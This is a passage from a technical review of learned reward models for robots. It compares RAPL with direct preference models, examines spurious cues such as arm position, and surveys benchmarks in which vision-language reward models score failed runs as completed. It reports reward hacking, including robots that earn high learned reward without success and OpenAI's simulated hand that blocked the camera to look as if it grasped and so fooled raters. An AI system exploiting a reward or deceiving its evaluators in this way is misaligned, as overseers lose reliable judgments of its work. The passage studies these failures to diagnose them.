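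A direct reward model with a linear head also has a class activation map, and in simulation the known positions of the objects could supply the target for that map. The penalty would then act on real contributions to the score. Applying it to the channel-averaged map of a model like RAPL would be a mistake, because rotating the embedding could improve the map without changing the reward. Even with a class activation map, a model could satisfy the penalty while still relying on the arm, since features in a square over an object can respond to the arm beside it. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* uses human gaze as its guide, but it trains policies rather than reward models.

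Unlike RAPL, *Masked IRL* (2025) constrains what the reward depends on. A language model reads an instruction along with a demonstration and marks which quantities in the scene matter. Training then penalises the reward for depending on the others. This avoids the ambiguity of attention maps, but it requires a scene described by separate quantities. For images, an engineer could render each frame twice with the arm in different places and penalise any difference in score.

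All these methods need a person or another model to decide what is irrelevant. Treating the gripper as irrelevant is safe in the grouping task, but not for preferences about the gripper, such as how it should hold a bag of chips.

### How often real rankings mislead

None of these experiments measured how common strong misleading cues are in rankings of ordinary robot videos. Hwang and colleagues made colour match the preference in every training pair, and Chen and colleagues fixed the strength of two of their cues at 90%. Nobody knows how close cues in real data come to either strength. The preference experiments also used simulated people to rank the videos.

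Tien and colleagues added no misleading cues, but they chose tasks in which learned rewards went wrong. In an extra task, where a simulated cheetah has to run, the fault appeared clearly only with the smallest data set. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Żołna and colleagues also tried four tasks without a deliberate cue. The standard imitation method failed on these tasks, while TRAIL matched the human demonstrators, so harmful cues can arise without being added deliberately, at least in imitation learning.

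For a given set of rankings, an engineer can estimate the risk before training anything. In the grouping task, the engineer would only need to rank each of the 150 triplets by the gripper's final distance from the goal and count how often this order matches the simulated person's. If the two orders almost always matched, the labels could hardly rule out a reward based on the arm.

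## Behavioural evidence: robots trained on the reward, and a change of robot

If a reward model scores the arm instead of the objects, a robot trained on it should learn to put its arm in the right places and neglect the task. The reward should also get worse when the arm is replaced with a different make. Tian and colleagues tested both predictions, and RAPL did better than the direct model each time. This is good evidence that RAPL's reward was better, but much weaker evidence that the direct model's reward was worse because it scored the arm.

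### Agreement with the true reward

The researchers compared each learned reward with $r^*$, frame by frame, on 100 videos. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the rewards and looks only at how they order the frames of a video. If a video has $n$ frames and $\delta_t$ is the difference between frame $t$'s rank under the two rewards, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t \delta_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

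Suppose the true reward ranks five frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the learned reward ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. These are the averages over the videos:

| Task | RAPL | Direct model | Best encoder trained without rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping, Franka arm | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
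| Grouping with distractors, Franka arm | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grouping, Kuka arm | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

In the distractor task, the table holds four cubes and two rectangular blocks, coloured red, green or the same blue as the goal region. The person wants the two blocks pushed to the goal together and doesn't care about colour. The true reward is the earlier grouping formula applied to the blocks, minus 0.1 times the cubes' total distance from their starting positions. The direct model's correlation was about a third lower than in the plain task, while RAPL's was slightly higher. Colour may explain the direct model's drop, but this task also has more objects and requires a grasp.

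An average of this kind can make a reward that follows the arm look better than it is. When the arm pushes both objects steadily to the goal, the gripper's closeness to the goal and the true reward rise together, and the correlation is 1. When an empty gripper moves to the goal and the objects stay put, the true reward is constant, so it doesn't rank the frames and the correlation is undefined. Such videos would best reveal that a reward follows the arm, but they add nothing to the average. A video in which the arm delivers the nearer object and abandons the other does reveal it, because the true reward falls as the gripper approaches the goal, so the correlation is −1. The result depends on how many of the hundred videos are of each kind, and the papers report only the average.

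### Success after training

Robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time in the Franka grouping task, close to the rate for robots trained on the true reward. With the distractors, they succeeded about 65% of the time. Robots trained on the other learned rewards, including the direct model's, did not succeed much more than 10% of the time in either task.

To find out whether the reward or the training was at fault, Tian and colleagues plotted the direct model's reward and the true success rate during training. After 350 rounds, the learned reward was high but true success was still near zero. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in Reacher and Feeding. The reward was at fault, because the robot had learned to get a high reward without succeeding at the task.

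The two curves do not show what the fault is. A high score could come from the arm, the background, or the objects with their distances measured wrongly. The failed robot's behaviour would help narrow this down, but the papers do not describe it. A robot rewarded for its gripper's position should move the gripper there with or without the objects.

Success also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from. In the two-dimensional task with an off-limits zone, robots trained on RAPL's reward reached 70% success after 10 rounds, while robots trained on the true reward needed 100. RAPL's reward cannot be more accurate than the true one, so something else must have helped, perhaps the guidance from following an expert video. Liang and colleagues point out that a policy's performance reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. A rising success rate can also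 hide a fault. In CriticHack, a study they cite, training against a fixed learned reward could increase both task success and wrong-object failures.

### Doubling the direct model's labels

With 300 rankings instead of 150, the direct model produced "slightly improved" robots. Tian and colleagues add that RAPL still outperformed it by 75% with half the data, but neither paper says what the 75% is a percentage of. If RAPL's success rate is 70%, the possible readings imply very different results for the direct model:

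| Reading of "75%" | Direct model's success with 300 rankings |
|---|---|
| 75 percentage points below RAPL | Less than zero |
| RAPL's rate is 75% higher | 40% |
| The direct model's rate is 75% lower | About 18% |

The first is impossible. The last fits best with a slight improvement on 10% or less, but that is a guess. The way the papers report increases doesn't settle it either, because the conference version describes a rise from 60% to 80% as 33%, and the extension describes the same rise as 20%.

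The results for smaller label sets are clearer. When Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on 100, 50 and 25 rankings, success fell from 70% to about 65%, 58% and 45%, respectively. Success stayed at 10% or below with an ordinary ImageNet encoder in the same matching formula, which is close to RAPL with no rankings. Even 25 rankings therefore greatly improved the embedding, and the matching formula alone cannot explain RAPL's success.

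### The missing experiment

Much of RAPL's lead over the direct model may still come from the matching formula, since the direct model has no expert videos to compare a frame with. RAPL's ten expert videos may not have required any extra labels, because the conference paper describes them as preferred videos from the ranked set.

The formula also limits how far a robot can exploit a mistake. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, and the transport plan moves a total mass of 1, so the reward for a whole run lies between −2 and 0. The robot gets the maximum only if its frames match the expert's. A direct model's score has no maximum, so a small reward for the arm can grow without limit, as the reward for joint speed did in Reacher. RAPL could therefore be the safer reward even if both embeddings encoded the arm equally.

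To separate the embedding from the formula, an engineer would need all four combinations of the two:

| Embedding | Learned score for each frame | Matching with expert videos |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model's | About 10% success or less | No result |
| RAPL's | No result | About 70% success |

To fill the upper right cell, the engineer would freeze the direct model's 32 numbers, put them into RAPL's formula with the same ten expert videos, and train robots on the result. If the direct model has only one output, the engineer could use the absolute difference instead of cosine distance, which can only be 0 or 2 between two single numbers. To fill the lower left cell, the engineer would freeze RAPL's embedding and fit a score on top of it with the Bradley-Terry formula and the same 150 rankings.

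If using the direct model's embedding in the matching formula produced 70% success, the formula would explain the gap, and the attention to the arm seen in the heat maps would have done little harm. If success stayed near 10%, the embedding would be the cause. Tian and colleagues' results with other encoders in the formula can't show which is true, because none of those encoders had learned from the rankings.

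Even a bad embedding would not prove that the arm caused the failures, because the embedding could also carry too little information about the objects. The engineer would have to change only the arm's influence, for instance by adding labelled videos in which the arm moves and the objects don't, and see whether robots trained on the new direct model succeed more often. Without these results, nobody has shown that the attention pattern in the heat maps caused the robots to fail.

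### From the Franka to the Kuka

Tian and colleagues used reward models trained on videos of a Franka arm to teach a Kuka arm the grouping task, without retraining the models. RAPL's reward again led to about as much success as the true reward, while success with the baselines was barely above zero.

Results were even better in a two-dimensional version. The ranked videos showed a short stick pushing the objects, and the learner was a medium stick, which can keep objects together more easily. Success rose from about 60% with the short stick to 80% with the medium one. If RAPL had mostly rewarded the medium stick for looking like the short one, this improvement would be hard to explain.

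The direct model's failure on the Kuka is little evidence about the effect of changing the arm, because robots trained on its reward had already failed on the Franka. The correlations are more informative because they could still fall. The direct model's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.31, a loss of 18%, and RAPL's fell from 0.59 to 0.47, a loss of 20%. These losses are similar, but the direct model's should have been larger if it had depended much more than RAPL on the look of the Franka.

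RAPL's success on the Kuka is also limited as evidence, because a new arm looks different but may follow much the same path. If the frozen ImageNet channels respond similarly to any gripper, a reward based on the gripper's position would still work after the change of robot. Even when the arms look different, the matching formula can rank the runs in the same order. If every Kuka frame were 0.3 farther from every Franka frame than a Franka frame would be, each run would lose 0.3 in total, and the order would stay the same.

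A harder test would keep the arm's appearance the same but change its path. For example, the robot could use a long-handled tool, so that the objects move as before while the gripper stays away from the goal.

### Other transfers between bodies

The closest independent test had the opposite result. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, used a two-dimensional task in which a stick or a gripper pushes three blocks into a zone. They trained reward models on videos of three bodies and tested them on a fourth, the medium stick. The direct model learned from 5,000 simulated comparisons. A second method trained an embedding on ranked triplets, as RAPL does, and then scored each frame by its squared distance from the average embedding of goal images.

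On 400 videos of the unseen body, the direct model ranked 85% of pairs correctly and the triplet method 67%. Robots trained on the direct model's reward also did much better, although the triplet method had used far more training data. The direct model's reward was still flawed, because after robots swept as many blocks as they could into the zone with a single push, it gave them little incentive to go back for the rest.

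Mattson and colleagues found the triplet result surprising and suggest two explanations, which are the mixed quality of their videos and their use of plain distance instead of optimal transport. Video quality is a doubtful explanation, because RAPL's own training videos were an even mix of good and bad. If the use of plain distance explains the result, much of RAPL's success would come from the matching formula.

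Their printed training formula also differs from RAPL's. For videos ranked $A$, $B$, $C$, RAPL requires $B$ to be closer to $A$ than $C$ is. Their formula requires $B$ to be closer to $A$ than to $C$, which a ranking does not imply. If the true rewards are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, $B$ is 0.7 from $A$ and only 0.2 from $C$. This may be a misprint, since the surrounding text describes $A$ as the reference video, but if the code uses the same formula, it could explain the poor result.

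They also tried something close to half of the missing experiment. They trained an encoder on pairwise preferences with the reward fixed as

$$\hat r(s) = -\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of a frame and $g$ that of the goal. It performed almost identically to the direct model, and they explain why. The encoder can learn $\phi(s) = \phi'(s) + g$ for any function $\phi'$, which cancels the goal and leaves a freely learned score that can't be positive. Such a formula constrains the reward only if the embedding is frozen before the formula goes on top, as in RAPL.

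In the same experiments, a learned reward's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how the trained robots behaved. One method sorted videos by quality and learned which frames correspond within each group. On the unseen body, its rank agreement across whole videos, measured by Kendall's tau (a relative of Spearman's correlation), was 0.52, compared with 0.61 for a network that recognised goal images. Yet robots trained on the first method's reward performed far better. The gap between 0.59 and 0.38 in the Franka task is no more reliable as a predictor of success.

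Unlike the RAPL papers, Verghese and Atkeson describe a robot misled by its own position. They compared their reward for object motion with VIP, a reward learned from videos of people. VIP scores a frame by how close its embedding is to that of a goal image. In the cloth-folding task, the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot skipped the first corner, moved its empty gripper straight to the opposite one and stopped there. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that VIP's reward depended too heavily on the robot's position.

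VIP also gave some reward to a robot that missed a microwave's handle and went through the motion of pulling. After about an hour of practice, the results on the physical robot were:

| Task | Before practice | After practice on VIP | After practice on object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

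VIP never saw a preference label, and its goal image included the gripper in its final position, so the same mistake arose in a different way. The cloth example is also a single run, but it shows that a real robot can receive a visual reward for the position of its gripper, and that the fault is easy to recognise when somebody reports what the robot did.

### Cups, forks and chips

The RAPL extension adds three tasks on a physical Franka, with rankings from a real person. The person wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, to hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and to pick up a bag of chips by its edge. Tian and colleagues started from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, which included behaviour that the person disliked. They trained RAPL on 20 rankings, used it to rank 200 more sets of the robot's own videos, and adjusted the policy to make the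 higher-ranked motions more likely. The person then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The scores are the share judged good:

| Task | Before adjustment | 100 hand-made rankings | RAPL, 20 | Direct model, 20 | Direct model, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

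With 20 rankings, RAPL did better than the direct model on all three tasks. With 60, the direct model matched the hand-made rankings on the cup task and improved on the fork task, but did not improve on the chips task. A difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts out of 15, so RAPL's lead over the hand-made rankings on the cup and chips tasks is weak evidence that it is better. RAPL's score of 0.8 on the cup task is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 55% to 93%.

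These tasks are an easier test than the simulated ones, because the reward model only had to rank videos from the starting policy and the robot was never trained on its score. Liang and colleagues distinguish selecting among candidates, which needs only their order, from training a policy on the reward, which exposes the reward model to a robot that optimises against it.

These experiments also do not test whether attention to the arm is harmful, because all three preferences concern the gripper. RAPL's success suggests that its embedding kept information about the gripper when the labels depended on it. The direct model's improvement on the cup suggests that 20 rankings were too few for it, which might also explain part of its failure in simulation.

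### When the person is fooled

A robot can also earn a high reward for a useless action when the reward model has learned exactly what the human feedback taught it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing the videos mistook this for a grasp and approved of it.

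The error here came from the labels, not the choice of features. A reward model that attended only to the hand and the object would have made the same mistake, and its heat map would have looked sensible. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. More comparisons from the original view would have reinforced the error.

The failures in the grouping task cannot have this cause, because the simulated person ranked videos by the objects' true positions rather than the images. With a real person, an engineer can distinguish the two faults by showing them the robot's highest-scoring videos, first from the usual camera and then from another angle. If the person rejects a video on the first view, the reward model must have learned the wrong thing. If they reject it only after seeing the second view, the first view misled them and the reward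 model learned their mistake.

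## Benchmark tests of large vision-language reward models

The direct model and RAPL each learned a single task from at most a few hundred rankings. But many reward models published in 2025 and 2026 are meant to cover many tasks and robots. Researchers build them from vision-language models, which are large transformers trained on images and text. Each reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and returns a score for success or progress.

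Liang and colleagues tested 27 large vision-language reward models on recordings of real robots, and some rewarded many failed runs as much as completed ones. These models might still be less likely to mistake the arm's movement for success than a model trained on 150 rankings of Franka videos, because they learn from far more varied data.

### From 150 rankings to millions of examples

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tuned the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Each of their 45,072 training examples pairs a video and an instruction with a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Like Tian and colleagues, they froze the image encoder, but trained the language layers that follow it instead of a single linear layer.

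Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. They made failure examples by changing a video's instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as no success for "clean the pot on the stove". They also made failures by cutting successful videos short and keeping the original instruction.

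Changing a video's instruction leaves the arm's movement the same, so a reward model can't fit both examples by scoring movement alone. It could still fit them by checking whether the arm made the kind of movement that the instruction names. Cutting videos short doesn't remove this second shortcut, because an arm that stops early gets a low score and an arm that finishes gets a high one. Neither method produces a video in which the arm completes the right movement but leaves the object behind. Those videos have to come from real failures, which Lee and colleagues took from RoboArena, a set of robot trials that people had scored.

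They also trained the smaller model without the artificial failures. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and the correct score.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs to train on the artificial failures. But they used the same methods to make the failures in most of the benchmark, so part of the gain probably comes from the test's resemblance to the training data. On RoboArena, where the failures happened naturally, training on the artificial ones made almost no difference.

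Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine* (a different group from Tian's), used 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video. Their model receives the instruction, images of the start and the goal, and a "before" and an "after" image. It returns a number called a hop. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, the hop is

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{1 - \Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress rises,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls.} \end{cases}$$

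When progress $\Phi$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, it covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. When it falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the hop is −0.43. To obtain $\Phi$, annotators marked the key moments of expert demonstrations, and software spaced points evenly between those moments and numbered them in order. The labels therefore follow the order of events in a demonstration, and each example of lost progress pairs a later frame with an earlier one that comes after it in the example. A real robot loses progress differently, for instance by dropping an object and moving on.

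Tan and colleagues also labelled pairs of frames taken at nearly the same moment as zero progress, to teach the model that "visual similarity implies zero progress". In the earlier example with two features, the reward model needed to learn the opposite, that an arm can move a long way without making any progress.

They write that the mixture of robots teaches their model to focus on changes in the objects rather than on the robot's motion. About a quarter of the raw frames show people, which makes any one arm's appearance a poor cue. But a human hand also stops moving when the task is finished, so these videos do much less to rule out movement as a cue.

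### A benchmark of real failures

The benchmark by Liang and colleagues, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five robots, with up to three cameras per run. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures occurred naturally. Annotators checked when each part of a task succeeded, failed or was undone, and a program turned these events into a progress curve that falls when the robot loses progress.

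Four groups of videos separate success from things that usually accompany it. The Action–Effect group includes videos of robots wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In the Constraint group, the robot may handle an object competently but choose the wrong one or put it in the wrong place. In the Reversal group, the robot achieves a result but later undoes it. The Visibility group contains runs filmed by cameras that miss the decisive part.

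Nineteen of the 27 models were specialised for judging robots. Seven were general commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the remaining model returned probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed runs from the Action–Effect and Constraint groups received a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task.

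| Model | Failed runs scored like completed ones |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3 billion weights | 56% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| LRM-8B | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

With 34 runs, a 3% difference is a single run, so the order of the top four means little. The gap between the top four and the bottom five is too large to be due to chance.

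The models did worse at following progress during a run. Liang and colleagues took one frame per second and checked whether each model's score moved in the same direction as true progress. Progress fell in only 1,702 of 17,381 changes, so they used a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rises and falls equal weight. Always answering "rising" would score 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised models tested with one camera scored lower than that, and the best one-camera result was 0.632, from GPT-6.1 Sol.

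### Movement, time and eyesight

A high score for a failed run does not show which cue produced the score. LRM-8B's output stayed the same in 73% of the changes, so it would often give failed and completed runs similar scores. The other models need further analysis.

For each run, Liang and colleagues also drew a second curve, which adds up credit for completed actions even if their results are later lost. This curve provides the most direct evidence about movement. In 922 changes, it rose but true progress did not. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 reported progress in these cases 9 to 10 percentage points more often than when neither curve rose, so their judgments depended partly on the robot having done something. The effect is modest, and the comparison does not isolate the arm's movement, because a completed action usually moves an object too.

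In one run, a robot putting flowers in a vase failed three times before two flowers stayed in. The score Claude Opus 5.5 gave rose while the robot carried each flower and fell when the carrying stopped, whether or not the flower stayed in the vase. It ended near zero even though half the task was complete. A score based on the flowers' final positions would not behave like this, but Claude's score could have been following the moving flower rather than the moving arm.

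In another run, the robot made a watering motion without watering the plant, and the can later tipped over. Six of the nine plotted models kept their scores the same or raised them after the failed watering. They may have been responding to the movement, but a thin stream of water is also hard to see on video, so they may not have detected that it was missing.

Placements in the wrong destination are weaker evidence about the arm than they first appear. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion. The object had moved into a basket, so a model that looked only at the object could make the same mistake if it didn't check the basket against the instruction. The aggregate results fit this explanation, since a model needs the instruction to tell a wrong placement from a success, but not to recognize a drop as a setback.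 After the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly, every general model reported lost progress 10 to 36 percentage points more often than it did overall. After a placement in the wrong destination, the difference was at most 4 points.

Elapsed time is another cue that rises with movement. A score that counts seconds orders the frames of a successful video perfectly, and Liang and colleagues found that it beat every model on the standard test of frame order. They also tested 131 runs in which progress fell at some point or never reached completion. For 17 of the 27 models, the score correlated more closely with time than with progress on most of these runs, but the typical difference between the correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any model. After a robot knocked a bookshelf off a table, the scores of PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before, which would be consistent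 with scores that follow either elapsed time or arm movement.

Some apparent errors come from the question format. In one format, the general models had to rate the second of two frames as better or worse, with no option for "unchanged". On 22 videos that showed none of the task, six of the seven models rated 55% to 99% of the changes between frames as progress. When the same models scored all the frames of a video at once and could repeat a score, their scores showed progress in at most 7% of the changes. The first result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would rate these videos if "unchanged" were an option.

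The RAPL group has found a similar problem on a physical robot. According to Liang and colleagues, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy observed in *Position* that learned reward models give too much reward to behaviour that human judges reject because it only superficially resembles the task. This shows that the fault matters in practice, but "superficially resembles" could refer to the arm, the object or many other things.

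### Errors that the developers report

Lee and colleagues tested their models on their own benchmark. The larger model ranked first of 22, with an average error of 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. One person checked each test example against its label, which helps catch wrong labels, but the benchmark could still favour the training method Lee and colleagues used.

They also trained a physical robot with three sources of reward and counted successes in 20 attempts.

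| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, reward models with lower error tended to produce more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. By contrast, Tien and colleagues had found that accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour. The difference may come from how the robots learned. Lee and colleagues gave one reward at the end of each run, and the robot learned only by adjusting the random input to a policy that already imitated demonstrations. A robot trained this way has less freedom than one that learns from scratch to discover strange behaviour, such as the spinning arm in Reacher.

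The researchers' analysis of individual mistakes covers three chosen examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's rival model, so it gives no error rate. In the first, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. In the second, the drawer opened, but the model gave 2 out of 5, and its description stopped before the drawer moved. In the third, the model gave full marks even though the toy monkey was still in the gripper above the towel.

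A score that follows the arm's movement could explain the closed-drawer case but not the open-drawer case, where the arm made the same kind of movement successfully and got a low score. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model understands the scene in general but misses details such as contact and the end of the action, which would explain all three cases. The model's descriptions are only suggestive, because it wrote them in answer to a separate question and may have computed the scores in another way.

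Tan and colleagues also tested their own 8-billion-parameter model on 180 runs, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. With several cameras, the model classified 92.8% of the runs correctly. With one camera it classified 83.9% correctly, the same as GPT-5. Its advantage over GPT-5 in this test therefore came entirely from the extra views, which helped when, for example, the robot's hand covered the block it was stacking.

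Their robots learn from a formula that adds potential shaping to a reward for finishing:

$$r = g + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $g$ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. As the theory of shaping implies, errors in $\Phi$ cannot change the best policy if $g$ is correct. But the software sets $g$ to 1 whenever the model's own estimate of $\Phi$ reaches 0.95. If an empty gripper at the goal reached that value, the robot would collect the full reward for finishing. Such errors were evidently uncommon once the researchers had tuned the model on one demonstration of each new task, because the robots succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on eight physical tasks. Without that demonstration, the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones, and average success on three tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%.

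Tan and colleagues offer an optional check that estimates progress once from the start image and once from the goal image, and gives the result less weight when the two estimates disagree. This should catch some errors on unfamiliar images. But both estimates come from the same network, so the check would miss a shortcut that affects them equally.

Liang and colleagues describe two other models that use related checks. TrustRoboReward edits its training labels where scores and comparisons contradict each other, for example when one video has the lower score but wins the comparison. This removes noise but not a shortcut that scores and comparisons share, because labels that agree can still be wrong in the same way. RARM estimates progress by matching the robot's video to a reference video, much as RAPL does, and gives less weight to uncertain matches. Liang and colleagues note that nobody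 has tested whether its confidence falls when the camera misses the decisive event.

### A new robot, camera or scene

RoboReward's average hides large differences between data sets. The table compares it with the Qwen3-VL model that it started from.

| Test data | Error before tuning | Error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 0.892 | 0.665 |
| Freiburg Franka Play | 1.385 | 0.473 |
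| Austin VIOLA (Franka) | 0.700 | 1.200 |
| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | 1.085 | 1.394 |

Tuning on robot data made the model clearly worse on the last two data sets. VIOLA uses the Franka, one of the most common arms in the training data, so an unfamiliar robot can't explain its result. VIOLA supplied only 167 of the training examples, compared with 2,856 from the Freiburg set, so its tasks or camera angles may have been unfamiliar. The data sets differ in robot, camera, room and task, so the errors are not enough to determine which of these mattered.

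Tan and colleagues usually measure whether a model puts the frames of a video in the right order. Using one camera, their 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true order on held-out videos from the data sets it was trained on. Liang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.389 on successful runs in RRM-Bench-1K. Some of this drop may come from their setup, which put the same picture in all three camera slots and left the goal image blank.

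Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of the camera alone by having models score the same moments of the same runs from a good view and a poor one. With the poor view, 24 of 26 models did worse, by up to 0.129 on the measure that weights rises and falls equally. In one successful run, Claude Opus 5.5 gave full marks from the front camera and 0.04 from a wrist camera that couldn't show the object going into the drawer. The robot moved identically in both videos, which is evidence against a pure movement cue in this case. When the Robo-Dopamine models were also given the other cameras, their scores improved by 0.07 to 0.10, so a missing view accounts for part of their errors.

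The choice of main camera affected results even when a model received every view. On 18 clips, all seven models tested changed their reported direction of progress more often when the main camera was swapped than when the same input was run twice.

Neither paper isolates the background in this way. Tan and colleagues changed the background for robots they had already trained, and the number of successes on three tasks fell from 19 or 20 out of 20 attempts to between 16 and 19. This measures the policy, which can fail on a new background even if the reward model would score its attempts without error. None of the four groups in RRM-Bench-1K changes only the background or only the arm. The benchmark also compares only the models' outputs, so it has no attention maps to compare with the RAPL figure.

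### Whether scale removes the cue

The argument for scale is that a cue stops predicting success when the data are varied enough. Experiments by Hwang and colleagues support this for colour, since nearly half of the improvement came from adding tasks in which colour had the opposite relation to success. In a collection from many laboratories, the table, the lighting and the make of the robot also vary, so none of them should keep predicting success.

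Training on more demonstrations should weaken a reward model's dependence on the background much more than its dependence on the robot's movement. In nearly every successful demonstration, on every robot, the arm finishes its movement as the task is completed, so more demonstrations only repeat the correlation. This is an inference, but the high scores for failed runs are consistent with it.

Network size seems to matter little by itself. Within each series of models that Liang and colleagues tested, the larger version scored between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher than the smaller one. They recommend training on more real failures, but this has not fully solved the problem so far. VLAC-Cut, which was trained on runs with failures and recoveries, detected lost progress better than any other specialised model with one camera, yet it gave half of the 34 failed runs scores similar to those of completed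 runs.

However, the cues that large models use may be harder to identify. Eleven of the 22 models in RoboRewardBench were available only through a restricted interface, which rules out probes, gradients and maps of their internal features. The open models allow all of these, but they compute their scores through many transformer layers, so no simple map adds up to the score as it can for a direct model with average pooling. Their attention weights are also available, but the dispute about what such weights explain applies here too.

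Large reward models are easier than the small networks to test using only inputs and outputs. One general model can score a thousand videos of 52 tasks, and an engineer can keep a video fixed and change only the instruction. Tests with edited images also work on closed models. Robo-Dopamine is especially easy to test this way because it already compares two images. An engineer could give it two frames of the grouping task in which only the arm has moved, and repeat the test with several cameras and many table textures. The correct hop is zero, so a consistently positive hop as the gripper nears the goal would show that the model rewards the arm's position.
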